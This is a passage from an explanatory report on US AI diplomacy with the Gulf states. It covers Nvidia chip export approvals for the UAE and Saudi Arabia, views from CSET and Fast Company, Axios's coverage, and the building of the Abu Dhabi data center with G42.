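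*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the deals also benefit the US by bringing Gulf money into American AI development and giving the US a chance to build security and governance rules into the data centers. CSET warned that without such rules and continued US leverage, the projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

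Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025) takes the opposing view that no number of chips would persuade the Gulf states to break with China. Goodrich had told Snyder much the same, that they would always be "hedging their bets". That counts against the most ambitious hopes for the deals, but the US could still gain if the Gulf states bought Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's while still trading with China in other goods. The gain would depend on how well the US could check who was using the chips.

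Snyder's story did include a judgment, in Axios's own voice, that the "business camp" was ahead and was "forging ahead with deals before clear policy guidelines are in place." Two days later she published another story on the deals, "Trump's Gulf gamble," which CSET says she co-wrote with Dave Lawler.

Approvals took months, and AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* reports that the deals had stalled by the autumn. In October 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly granted Nvidia its first licenses, for American customers in the UAE. In November it approved 70,000 Nvidia chips for state-backed companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, far fewer than the million or more under discussion in May for the UAE alone. Work on the Abu Dhabi site has gone ahead, and BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* lists Cisco, Oracle and SoftBank among the companies building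 the site's first phase with the Emirati firm G42.
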